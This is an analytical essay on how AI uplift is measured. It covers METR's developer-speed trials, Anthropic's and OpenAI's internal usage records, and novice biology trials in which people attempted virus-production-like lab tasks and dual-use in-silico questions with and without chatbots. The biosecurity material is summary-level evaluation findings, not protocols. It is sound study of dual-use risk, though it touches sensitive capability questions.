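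The minus signs mean that people finished faster with AI. They are easy to misread because METR reports a "speedup" of −18% and −4%, which literally means a slowdown. Even Denicola's careful essay gives the first trial's interval as −40% to −2%, which on METR's scale would mean that AI saved time.

Other accounts get the direction right but overstate the finding. In *METR’s developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) responded to posts claiming that METR had measured an 18% productivity boost. The 18% comes from only ten people, and both intervals in the second trial include zero effect. METR also did not present the figure as a reliable estimate. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain that they no longer trusted the data and planned to change the method.

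The results in the first two rows (19% slower and 18% faster) are not directly comparable, because six of the original 16 developers did not return and the tasks, models and pay had all changed. Based on what participants told them, the METR researchers think it likely that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. They call their data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

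### People and tasks missing from the data

METR's main concern was that the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI were not in the trial. Participants had to give up AI on about half their tasks, and more developers than before said they did not want to do that. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding any issue that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

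For example, suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 5% on 60 of them and by 50% on the other 40, so the average saving is 23%. If the developer holds back half of the 40, the average saving on the remaining tasks falls to 16%, and if the developer holds back all 40, it falls to 5%. The coin flip still gives an unbiased estimate for the submitted tasks, but those tasks are no longer typical of the developer's work.

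Tasks that developers abandon after the coin flip cause a different problem, because they make the two groups of tasks less comparable. Some developers in the second trial were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the tasks that are going slowly without AI, the remaining ones will make work without AI look faster than it is. The regression can adjust for difficulty that the developer foresaw, but not for a bug that turned out to be much worse than it looked.

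METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up for these developers. It adds that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the bias. However, the missing developers are likely to include the heaviest users of AI, so the estimates could be roughly right for a typical participant but far too low for someone who has reorganized their work around agents.

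Other problems could push the result either way. Some developers said the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. A comparison of times leaves out the benefit of any tests that people wrote with AI but would otherwise have skipped, as well as any extra work later because they accepted messier code.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers lost less money by refusing to work without AI, and some who refused might have agreed at the old rate. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the refusals. Still, 57 developers agreed to work without AI on some of their tasks, so Bowley overstates the evidence in saying that developers are now so reliant on AI that they won't work without it.

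A refusal also shows only that someone prefers to work with AI, not necessarily that AI makes them faster. One of the original developers hesitated to return partly because they "really like using AI", and Denicola enjoyed some tasks more with AI even when it did not save him time. METR's argument that those who refused had more to gain is plausible, but it relies partly on the same kind of self-assessment that proved wrong in the first trial.

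### Several agents at once

A developer who hands a task to an agent can start something else while the agent runs. Some participants told METR that this made it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR considered this problem less serious than the people and tasks missing from the study, but it affects the time measurement itself and would remain even if everyone took part.

Suppose a task takes two hours by hand. A developer with agents starts three such tasks at the same time, and all three are done after three hours. Each needs 40 minutes of the developer's attention for writing instructions, answering questions and checking the result.

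| Measure | By hand | With agents | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time from start to finish of a task | 2 hours | 3 hours | 50% slower |
| Tasks finished per hour | 0.5 | 1 | Twice as fast |
| Active human time per task | 120 minutes | 40 minutes | Three times as fast |

All three rows describe the same afternoon but differ in how they count time when the developer or a task is waiting. Clock time counts the full three hours for each task, although the developer spent less than a quarter of that time attending to it. Tasks per hour counts the afternoon once and divides it among the three tasks.

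The gap between twofold and threefold comes from the developer's spare time. In three hours, the developer could finish one and a half tasks by hand. Three agent tasks at 40 minutes each take two hours of attention, which leaves one of the three hours free. If the developer spends that hour waiting, output only doubles. If the developer could fill it with more agent tasks, each also needing 40 minutes, three hours would cover four and a half tasks and output would triple. The developer could therefore reach the threefold figure only with enough suitable tasks and no time lost switching between them.

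METR's trials relied on developers to report the time they spent. In this example, one person might reasonably enter three hours for each task, another might divide the afternoon among the tasks and enter one hour for each, and a third might count only the 40 minutes of attention each task received. These entries would produce changes of +50%, −50% and −67% for identical work. A mixture of them could average anywhere between those extremes, including near zero.

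In paired mode, the three measures give nearly the same result, so a trial can use whichever is easiest to record. Denicola mostly worked on one task at a time, and he thought the best hope for real gains was to stop working that way. He would now write detailed instructions for all nine of his AI-allowed tasks, run the tasks in parallel, and review one agent's code while the others continued. An agent that wasted half an hour looking for a file would then delay him very little.

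Random assignment by task is also poorly suited to this way of working. A developer may start an agent on an AI-allowed task and, while waiting, work on a task that must be done by hand. If the agent interrupts with questions, the by-hand task takes longer, and the trial counts some of the time spent on AI as time without it. Recht's objection about independence applies more strongly here than it did to the first trial. Banning AI on half the tasks also leaves fewer to run in parallel, so the trial may limit the parallel work that produces the gain.

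### When AI changes what people work on

Even a perfect record of time would leave open which tasks to time. Some participants told METR that they attempted different kinds of work with agents, choosing tasks that suited AI. In a note from May 2026, METR distinguishes three measures of uplift. The first covers old tasks, the ones people did before they had AI. The second is the change in the value of what they produce. The third covers new tasks, the ones they choose once they have AI. METR argues that

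uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks.

For example, a developer without AI might spend six hours a day on design and two on writing tests. If AI makes test writing four times as fast but doesn't speed up design, the same work takes 6.5 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 1.23.

Because AI has made tests quicker, the developer now spends four hours on design and four on tests. Those tests would have taken 16 hours by hand, so this day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI. The uplift on the new tasks is 20 ÷ 8, or 2.5.

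The gain in value lies somewhere between these figures. With AI, the developer could have kept the old mix and produced 1.23 times as much of it, so the new mix must be worth at least that much to a developer who chose it freely. Without AI, the developer could have produced the new mix at 1/2.5 of its present volume, but preferred the old one. The new day's output therefore can't be worth more than 2.5 times the old one. (This assumes that value rises in proportion to the amount produced and that people choose sensibly.)

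A developer who says that AI makes them three times as fast may be thinking of the new tasks. They may be right about those tasks and still produce much less than three times the value, which would help explain why the people METR surveyed reported larger gains in speed than in value. The new tasks also make the second trial harder to interpret. Developers who withheld the tasks best suited to AI lowered the estimate, but if others submitted work they would never have attempted by hand, the time saved on that work overstates the gain in value.

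### Comparing two models on a fixed task

After the second trial, METR listed several ways to continue, including having everyone work on the same fixed task. It has also turned to indirect evidence, such as estimating the speed-up of Anthropic's researchers from how much code they merge. In November 2026, it published a pilot of the fixed-task approach, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to minimize the running time of a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further on new data. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5.

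People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 active hours to match the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. METR reports this as a 1.8-fold speed-up (8 divided by 4.4). The figure compares how long people took to reach the same level of performance, not how fast their scripts ran.

The design addresses each of the main problems in the second trial. Every participant has AI, so people who refuse to work without it have much less reason to decline to take part, although those used to the newest model might still dislike getting an older one. Participants cannot hold back tasks, because METR sets the only one. Only active time counts, so an hour in which an agent runs unattended does not use up the participant's time budget. The script's running time can be measured, so the result depends less on anyone's opinion of how well the work went.

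In exchange, the pilot cannot measure uplift over working without AI. Let t₀ be the active time that a person without AI would need to reach the level that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight hours. Then

uplift with Fable 5 = t₀ ÷ 4.4 = (t₀ ÷ 8) × 1.8.

The pilot measured only Fable's uplift over Opus, which was 1.8. If people without AI would also need eight hours to reach the same level, Opus adds nothing and Fable's uplift over working without AI is 1.8. If they would need 16 hours, it is about 3.6. If they would need only six, Opus slowed them down and Fable's uplift is about 1.4. The result therefore measures how much the newer model improved on the older one for this task, and is not the next point in a series with the +19% and −18%.

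The 1.8 ratio also depends on the level chosen for the comparison. If people with Opus had made all their progress in the first four and a half hours and then got stuck, Fable users who matched their eight-hour result at 4.4 hours would hardly have been faster. The ratio is most informative when people improve steadily until the end. In a July 2026 note on a related measure, METR gives the same warning about tasks on which progress comes in jumps.

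According to the same note, computing for experiments is a substantial part of the cost of frontier AI research. Active human time does not include this cost. A participant whose agent runs dozens of trial versions of the script overnight uses no more of the eight hours than one whose agent runs a single version, but a laboratory would have to pay for the extra computing.

Part of the difference between the groups could come from what the models can do without help. If Fable 5 could speed up the script just as much by itself, the people in its group added little, and the comparison would be close to an ordinary benchmark of two agents. METR expects people and AI together to do significantly better than AI alone on some optimisation problems. A tester could check whether this problem is one of them by running each model by itself on the same script, with a similar compute budget.

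Making a script faster is also unusually well suited to agents, since they can measure every change and keep whatever works. The open-ended research projects that Kirgis and colleagues set had no such measure of progress, and agents failed at them largely because of poor judgement about what to try. A better model might help a person either more or less on that kind of work, and one task is not enough to tell which. METR calls the experiment a pilot of a method and published it as a research note, which gets less review than its full reports.

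## Trials of novices on biology tasks

The developers in METR's trials usually knew their projects better than the model did. Biosecurity researchers worry about the reverse case, in which someone without training uses a model to do work that once needed an expert. Two studies from February 2026 tested this with models from around the middle of 2025, and they seem to disagree. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Those with AI completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than those with only the internet. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices problems to solve on a computer and found that AI multiplied their odds of a right answer by about four. (This is a different Zhang from the one who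 compared harnesses.)

### Trials with about ten people

AI companies ran some of the earlier trials. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic had novices work with its models over extended periods when evaluating Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4. It found notable uplift on acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Such trials typically tested one model at a time, and earlier uplift studies sometimes had only 8 to 10 participants. A positive result from so few people can justify adding safeguards, but it can't reliably show how much the model helps.

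Hong and colleagues point out that most public studies, including one OpenAI published in 2024, tested only written planning and searches for information. Someone who writes a better plan with AI may still be unable to carry it out.

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, tried to measure practical skill directly. They gave a routine three-day task to ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five could use only the internet. Three people with AI and one without it finished the task on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. A final chemical test confirmed the product for three of the four with AI and two of the three without.

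If AI made no difference and four of the ten people would have succeeded either way, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. Experts also gave hints to people who got stuck, so the totals overstate what novices could do without expert help. The pilot is consistent with some uplift but provides almost no information about its size.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that trials of novices shouldn't aim for statistical power. People differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure, for a single yes-or-no test to mean much. They prefer to divide the work into stages and record what people do at each one, including their mistakes and how they use the model. Some of their most useful findings came from watching volunteers work. An earlier version of ChatGPT with voice and video told volunteers to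 press a red button on machines that had none, and o1's answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

Observations like these can explain why a model helps or misleads someone. But a government that wants to know whether AI doubles the number of people who succeed needs to compare large groups.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

To make that comparison, Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of experience in the main techniques. Everyone first had four hours of general training in how to use language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet, with AI search summaries blocked. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off.

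Together, the five tasks resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the researchers substituted harmless materials. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who graded the samples did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI and five without it completed the sequence.

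| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting accurately | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| Core sequence (cells, DNA and virus) | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference for growing cells came closest, and people with AI also succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% with AI and 62% without it succeeded, a significant difference. But the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, so this is suggestive evidence of a benefit on one task.

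Nine completions are too few to conclude much about the core sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had nearly a two-in-three chance of missing a real doubling of the odds of completion, from a rate of 6.6% to about 12%.

They later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once, which uses more of the data. It estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any benefit. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Still, it makes an average gain of threefold or more unlikely for novices with brief training and mid-2025 chatbots. The data are also consistent with a gain of 50%, or even a doubling, so they don't support the claim that AI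 was useless.

People with AI also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the AI group. (Active Site, which ran the trial, counts 16 of 17 in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*) These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also reached the first four, so a small lead at the start can carry through to the end. An analysis that accounts for the order of the steps gives a probability of 81% to 96% that AI helped, depending on the task.

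Participants with AI averaged 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes. Yet both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped.

The trial's null result surprised biology experts and people with strong forecasting records, who had predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents' forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result and each other's answers. They also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. The trial's result is useful as a baseline because it shows how often novices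 succeed without AI, which experts had disagreed about.

### Eight sets of tasks on a computer

Zhang and colleagues studied 57 people in two groups. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, answered written questions over two months, alternating between having access to AI and having only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program in Python. They worked on long coding and design tasks, usually one each, with or without AI. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half per question to 13 hours for the longest task. People with AI could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes a report.

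The headline figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, and odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17% with AI, which is roughly 3.5 times as high. The paper's summary incorrectly describes novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats this.

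Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight task sets. The table shows four of the eight, with average scores in percent.

| Task set | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (troubleshooting questions) | 5.1 | 27.7 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (practical questions) | 10.4 | 41.3 |
| ABC-Bench, DNA fragment task (coding) | 16.7 | 77.8 |
| Long-Form Virology (multi-part design) | 58.2 | 53.4 |

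These scores come from small samples. On most of the written sets, two people answered each question, and the same ten people gave all the answers. About 15 people attempted the DNA fragment task, so its large gap could reflect as few as seven successes out of nine in one group and one out of six in the other. The overall result is more reliable than any single row because it combines several hundred answers and the gap has the same direction in almost every row.

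Long-Form Virology is the exception, with a null result among 15 people. All of them received the published paper that describes the central method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of AI's advantage. If so, AI helped novices on the other tasks partly by finding information they would have struggled to find themselves, though one result from so few people can't confirm this.

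Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, they scored 27.7% and the experts scored 22.2%. On a test of basic molecular biology, they scored 25.3%, below the experts' 32.5%. However, novices had up to 90 minutes per question, while experts had 15 to 30.

The study gives good evidence that mid-2025 models raised novices' scores on hard biology questions. The scores don't support Zhang and colleagues' broader conclusion that people with little experience can now do work that used to take years of training, at least not as a general claim. Novices with AI still got most answers wrong, and when they said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time.

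### Novices against the model alone

The models often did better without the novices, much as they did in the exam and medical studies.

| Task set | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3 | 49.2 |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2 | 60.5 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3 | 41.1 (average) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8 | 10.7 (average), 21.1 (best) |

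The two columns come from different conditions. For these sets, each model received the question once, without examples, and had to mark every correct statement in a list of 4 to 10. Novices had much more time and could use several models and web search. That should have favoured the novices, so their large deficit on the first two sets suggests that they failed to use much of what the models could do. However, the formats may not match, because the paper lists LAB-Bench as a test in which people choose a single option.

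Novices beat even the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, but this is weak evidence that they added good judgement. The set had 18 questions, with one participant on each. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on it early because a few participants found some of its questions posted in full online. The novices' lead could have come from web search or from these leaked questions.

The comparison is least reliable for Long-Form Virology. The models did not receive the paper that the novices had. Two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and each refusal scored zero. Because of a mistake in the instructions, the researchers graded one part of the novices' work on seven criteria and the same part of the models' work on ten.

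### Physical and digital tasks

The intervals for the two main estimates overlap slightly when put on a common scale. Hong and colleagues report a ratio of success rates, with an interval that ends at 2.62, while Zhang and colleagues report a ratio of odds, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Starting from 5% accuracy, those odds ratios correspond to success rates about 2.4 and 5.3 times as high. AI probably did help more in the computer study, but the difference between the studies is smaller than "no effect" against "fourfold" suggests.

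Text probably helps more with thinking than with handling equipment, which is how *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* interprets the two studies. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT similarly found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory. The popularity of YouTube also fits this explanation, since a video can show a movement that is hard to describe.

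The results within the laboratory trial fit less well. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which depends heavily on manual technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. It did not help with assembling DNA, although that task begins with working out which pieces to join and how, which can be done entirely on a computer.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. They found that 27 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for this task used the wrong ones in their last attempt, and 4 more used the right ones with the wrong method. The original data had suggested that nearly all the failures were failures of technique, because 56 of the 60 had requested the right materials but only 12 ended up with the right DNA. But many of those 56 had also requested wrong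 materials.

That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate for the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% the original data implied. The rate would probably have been lower if everyone had chosen correctly, since people who work out the right plan may also be more careful in the laboratory.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice, so lack of manual skill was not the only barrier. But their counts cover just the AI group, and 14 people who had only the internet also completed the task. Without the same counts for the internet group, it is unclear whether bad advice caused extra mistakes or the models failed to prevent mistakes that novices would have made anyway.

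### How well the novices used the models

Another possibility is that the models knew enough but the novices didn't draw out or apply that knowledge, a problem that also occurs in other chat studies. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. Participants' total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, warns that such trials measure a model's ability and its users' skill together. If people are slow to learn how to use AI, a trial will underestimate what the model could do for a more practised user.

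Heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. Each additional standard deviation of use was associated with an estimated 1.39 times the odds of success (interval 0.71 to 2.73). Hong and colleagues read this as evidence against a simple link between use and success, but the interval is wide enough to include a strong link. The comparison is also not randomised, and people who are struggling may ask more questions.

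Participants' poor use of AI can't easily explain why the studies disagree, because it occurred in both. The novices in the computer study often scored below the models and still gained a lot. They may still have used AI better than the laboratory participants, since some had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, and 47 of the 57 could program. Neither study randomly varied the training, so neither can show how much more a week of practice would have helped than four hours.

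How much skill a user needs also depends on the model. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models performed much worse on poorly written prompts than 2026 models do. What looks like unskilled use in the laboratory trial may therefore be partly due to the models, and the same novices might get better answers from newer ones without more training.

### The limits of chat

In chat mode, a novice has to relay every question and result between the laboratory and the model. Transcripts from the laboratory trial suggest that this worked for growing cells, where participants got usable step-by-step instructions, but not for assembling DNA, which required the models to analyse genetic sequences. For that task, the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the internet group but requested the correct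 ones at a similar rate.

This shows that chat with those models failed at a particular step, but not whether the chat format caused the failure, because no group in the trial used the models in another format. An agent with sequence analysis software might have calculated the right choice and checked it before anyone entered the laboratory. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not apply when developers build additional scaffolding and tools around the models, and should not be used as a worst-case estimate.

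Rodriguez and colleagues' recount gives a rough idea of how much difference such an agent could have made. If it had led all 60 people who requested materials to the right choice and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people in the AI group would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. That is 32% of the group, compared with 18% in the internet group. Completion of the core sequence could have risen from 5% to at most 18%, because only 14 people in the AI group produced the virus, though time saved on the DNA task might have let a few more do so. These figures are optimistic, but they show that one faulty step on a computer could have hidden a large part of AI's potential effect.

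The computer study gives weak evidence that tools matter. Its largest gain was on a DNA design task, among people who could write and run code and so could do by hand some of what an agent's harness does automatically. The models were of the same generation as those in the laboratory study, but the tasks and participants differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of running code.

Several 2026 studies tested agents on related work, but without novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that agents outperformed the median expert on tasks in DNA design and laboratory automation. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote scripts for a laboratory robot, and all three real experiments that used them succeeded. The model's first versions contained errors, which it corrected when given the error messages. It had done worse in simulation, perhaps because it did not always check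 its own work there. A novice with access to a robot might be able to pass on error messages, but the researchers ran these experiments themselves and knew how to set them up.

Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that agents could take the first steps in using specialised biology software, which could make the software accessible to people with less expertise. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) tests agents on interpreting raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan DNA assembly, and states that it does not measure whether their plans improve laboratory results. These studies make it more plausible that an agent would have got the faulty step right, but none measures uplift.

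Newer models may also do better in plain chat. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they expect future trials could find more uplift. That prediction is reasonable for the 31 people whose plans were wrong, but less certain for the 17 who had the right pieces and method and still did not produce the DNA.

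## AI at work outside trials

People at work choose whether to use AI, which tasks to give it and how closely to watch it, whereas in a trial researchers decide who may use it. Usage logs, code records and staff surveys cover far more work than any trial, often with newer models, but they rarely include a comparison group.

### Which modes people choose

Anthropic sorts samples of conversations with Claude by how people divide the work, and publishes the totals in a dataset called the Anthropic Economic Index. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a whole task and takes what comes back. In the others, people refine a result in several rounds, ask for a check of their own work or try to learn something. In one week of February 2026, 33% of conversations in Claude.ai, the chat product, were directive. The share was 58% for the API, the interface through which other companies' software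 calls the model. (Directive use is broader than autonomous mode, since it includes someone who asks for a translation in a single message.)

People at AI companies have started delegating much larger pieces of work to AI. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by human working time. It relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so it could contain errors that a human rater would notice.

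People with the same tool and the same task can also use it very differently. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, describe a field experiment in which 244 consultants used GPT-4 on a business problem. Each had to recommend a brand and write a memo to the chief executive, with no instructions on how to work with the model. From nearly 5,000 exchanges, the researchers identified three patterns:

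- "Cyborgs" (60%) worked with the model at every step. They split the problem into parts, challenged its answers and asked it to check them.
- "Centaurs" (14%) kept control of the analysis and used the model for particular jobs, such as explaining a method or polishing their own text.
- "Self-automators" (27%) gave the model the data and instructions, then accepted its output with few or no changes.

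Centaurs recommended the right brand most often. Cyborgs and centaurs both wrote more persuasive memos than self-automators. A lot of back-and-forth with the model did not always protect cyborgs from errors, because some asked it to check a wrong answer and then believed the confident justification it produced.

The centaurs' lead in accuracy is based on about 34 people, who chose their own way of working. Consultants who already knew how to solve the problem may have needed the model less, in which case they would have scored well however they used it. The experiment shows that "people with GPT-4" includes very different kinds of users, but it can't show that a self-automator would do better by copying a centaur.

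### Why success rates by mode mislead

Anthropic's February data include full records for 258 kinds of task in both Claude.ai and the API, which seems to allow a comparison of modes on the same work. Success rates averaged about 16 percentage points higher in Claude.ai and were higher there on 85% of the tasks. Within the API, success averaged about 58% on tasks that users mostly delegated whole and over 80% on tasks they rarely delegated that way.

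Factors other than working step by step could explain some or all of the 16-point difference. Two jobs with the same label, such as fixing a website, can differ greatly in difficulty. The model that judged whether each conversation had succeeded may also have given more credit when a user stayed involved and seemed satisfied.

The main bias is that people choose a mode to suit the task. Suppose a team works on 100 tasks in each mode, with these results:

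| | Autonomous | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 90 tasks, 85% succeed | 20 tasks, 90% succeed |
| Hard tasks | 10 tasks, 30% succeed | 80 tasks, 55% succeed |
| All tasks | 79.5% succeed | 62% succeed |

Paired mode does better on both kinds of task, but autonomous mode looks 17.5 points better overall because the team gives agents the easy work. Task assignment can also make autonomous mode look worse than it is. For example, a company may automate cheap, high-volume work where it can tolerate many failures, and keep people involved where success matters more. Sorting tasks by difficulty helps only if the records include whatever people considered when they chose a mode, such as how clear the instructions were or how serious a mistake would be.

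### Research tasks at OpenAI

The same bias complicates OpenAI's records of its own research. The company published two reports under one title, and the November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers agent use, code, experiments and researchers' opinions. As The Rundown AI reports, OpenAI estimated how often agents finished delegated tasks without anyone stepping in:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
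|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Better models probably account for some of this rise, but the researchers also changed what they delegated. According to Udinmwen (2026), writing in TechRadar, agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. If these were the only two kinds of task, and checks grew from a tenth of the total to half, overall success would rise from 30% to 52% even if the agents did not improve.

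The figures could also understate the agents' improvement if tasks became harder within each row of the table. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level work.

In the September edition, OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long a person would need for each task and whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which can change the reported success rate a lot. For example, if agents clearly succeed on 30 of 100 tasks, clearly fail on 35 and the other 35 are uncertain, the reported rate is 30 out of 65, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%.

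Over the six months before that report, a human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks. Counting only unaided successes would have cut the success rate on those tasks by more than half. That drop doesn't measure the effect of human help, because people tend to step in when a run is going badly, and the agent might have recovered by itself in some of those cases.

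The distinction also helps reconcile two of OpenAI's statements. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, it reported that its agents finished only 35% of 4–8 hour tasks unaided. But the intern works under human direction, so people can correct its work, while the 35% figure excludes tasks where people helped.

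Other records show how much researchers use agents, which is easier to measure than how much they gain from them. In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, and by October for 5.7 per researcher. These figures include time agents spend repeating failed runs. Each researcher also ran more experiments, but the company's computing power had grown too.

OpenAI found that researchers were posting fewer questions in a main technical support channel, and one team stopped holding office hours. This suggests that researchers are asking agents some of the questions they used to ask colleagues, though it doesn't show whether the agents' answers are as good.

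### From merged code to uplift

Companies also ask staff how much AI helps them. In an Anthropic survey from March 2026, the median respondent reported producing four times as much with AI. OpenAI asked 101 people a hypothetical question, and the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. These answers show that people value the tools, but they are poor measurements of how much the tools help. METR (2026) criticised a different Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also cited its earlier finding that people answer such questions inaccurately. Developers in its first randomised trial thought AI made them faster when it actually slowed them down.

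Code records avoid that problem, but lines of code are hard to convert into a measure of useful work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It adds that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what the eightfold rise implies for a researcher's total output. His argument has five steps:

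1. Code output rose by a factor M = 8. Assume that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one.
2. Before AI, researchers spent a share w of their time on coding. Kwa uses w = 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable.
3. Total research output is Y = C^w × O^(1−w), where C is the amount of code and O is the amount of other work, such as planning and writing. In this standard economic formula, called Cobb-Douglas, extra code is worth less and less unless other work grows too.
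4. Assume that AI doesn't help with the other work, so O stays the same.
5. Output then rises by M^w = 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times.

The third step assumes a particular relationship between code and other work. The two could be complements, where more code adds little without more of the other work, or substitutes, where researchers can do more of one instead of the other. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with a more general formula, in which σ measures how easily one can replace the other.

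| Code and other work | Implied speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| Substitutes (σ = 2) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes because, for a given eightfold rise in code, less time spent coding implies a larger speed-up. With complements, researchers spend less time coding, so coding must have become extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for other work. With substitutes, they spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough. This stability is partly a coincidence, since it is greatest when M is close to e², or about 7.4.

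The estimate is much more sensitive to w, the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa keeps w at 0.5 throughout, although he is unsure of it. Under Cobb-Douglas, the uplift is 8^w, which is greater than 2 only if w is more than one third. If Anthropic's researchers spent 30% of their time coding before AI, their uplift would be about 1.9.

The first step is also doubtful, because AI may write longer code for the same function. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Kwa uses a middle value of 1.83, which reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. He applies this correction to a version of the model in which AI speeds up routine code more than important code, and gets an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08, compared with 2.33 to 2.66 without the correction.

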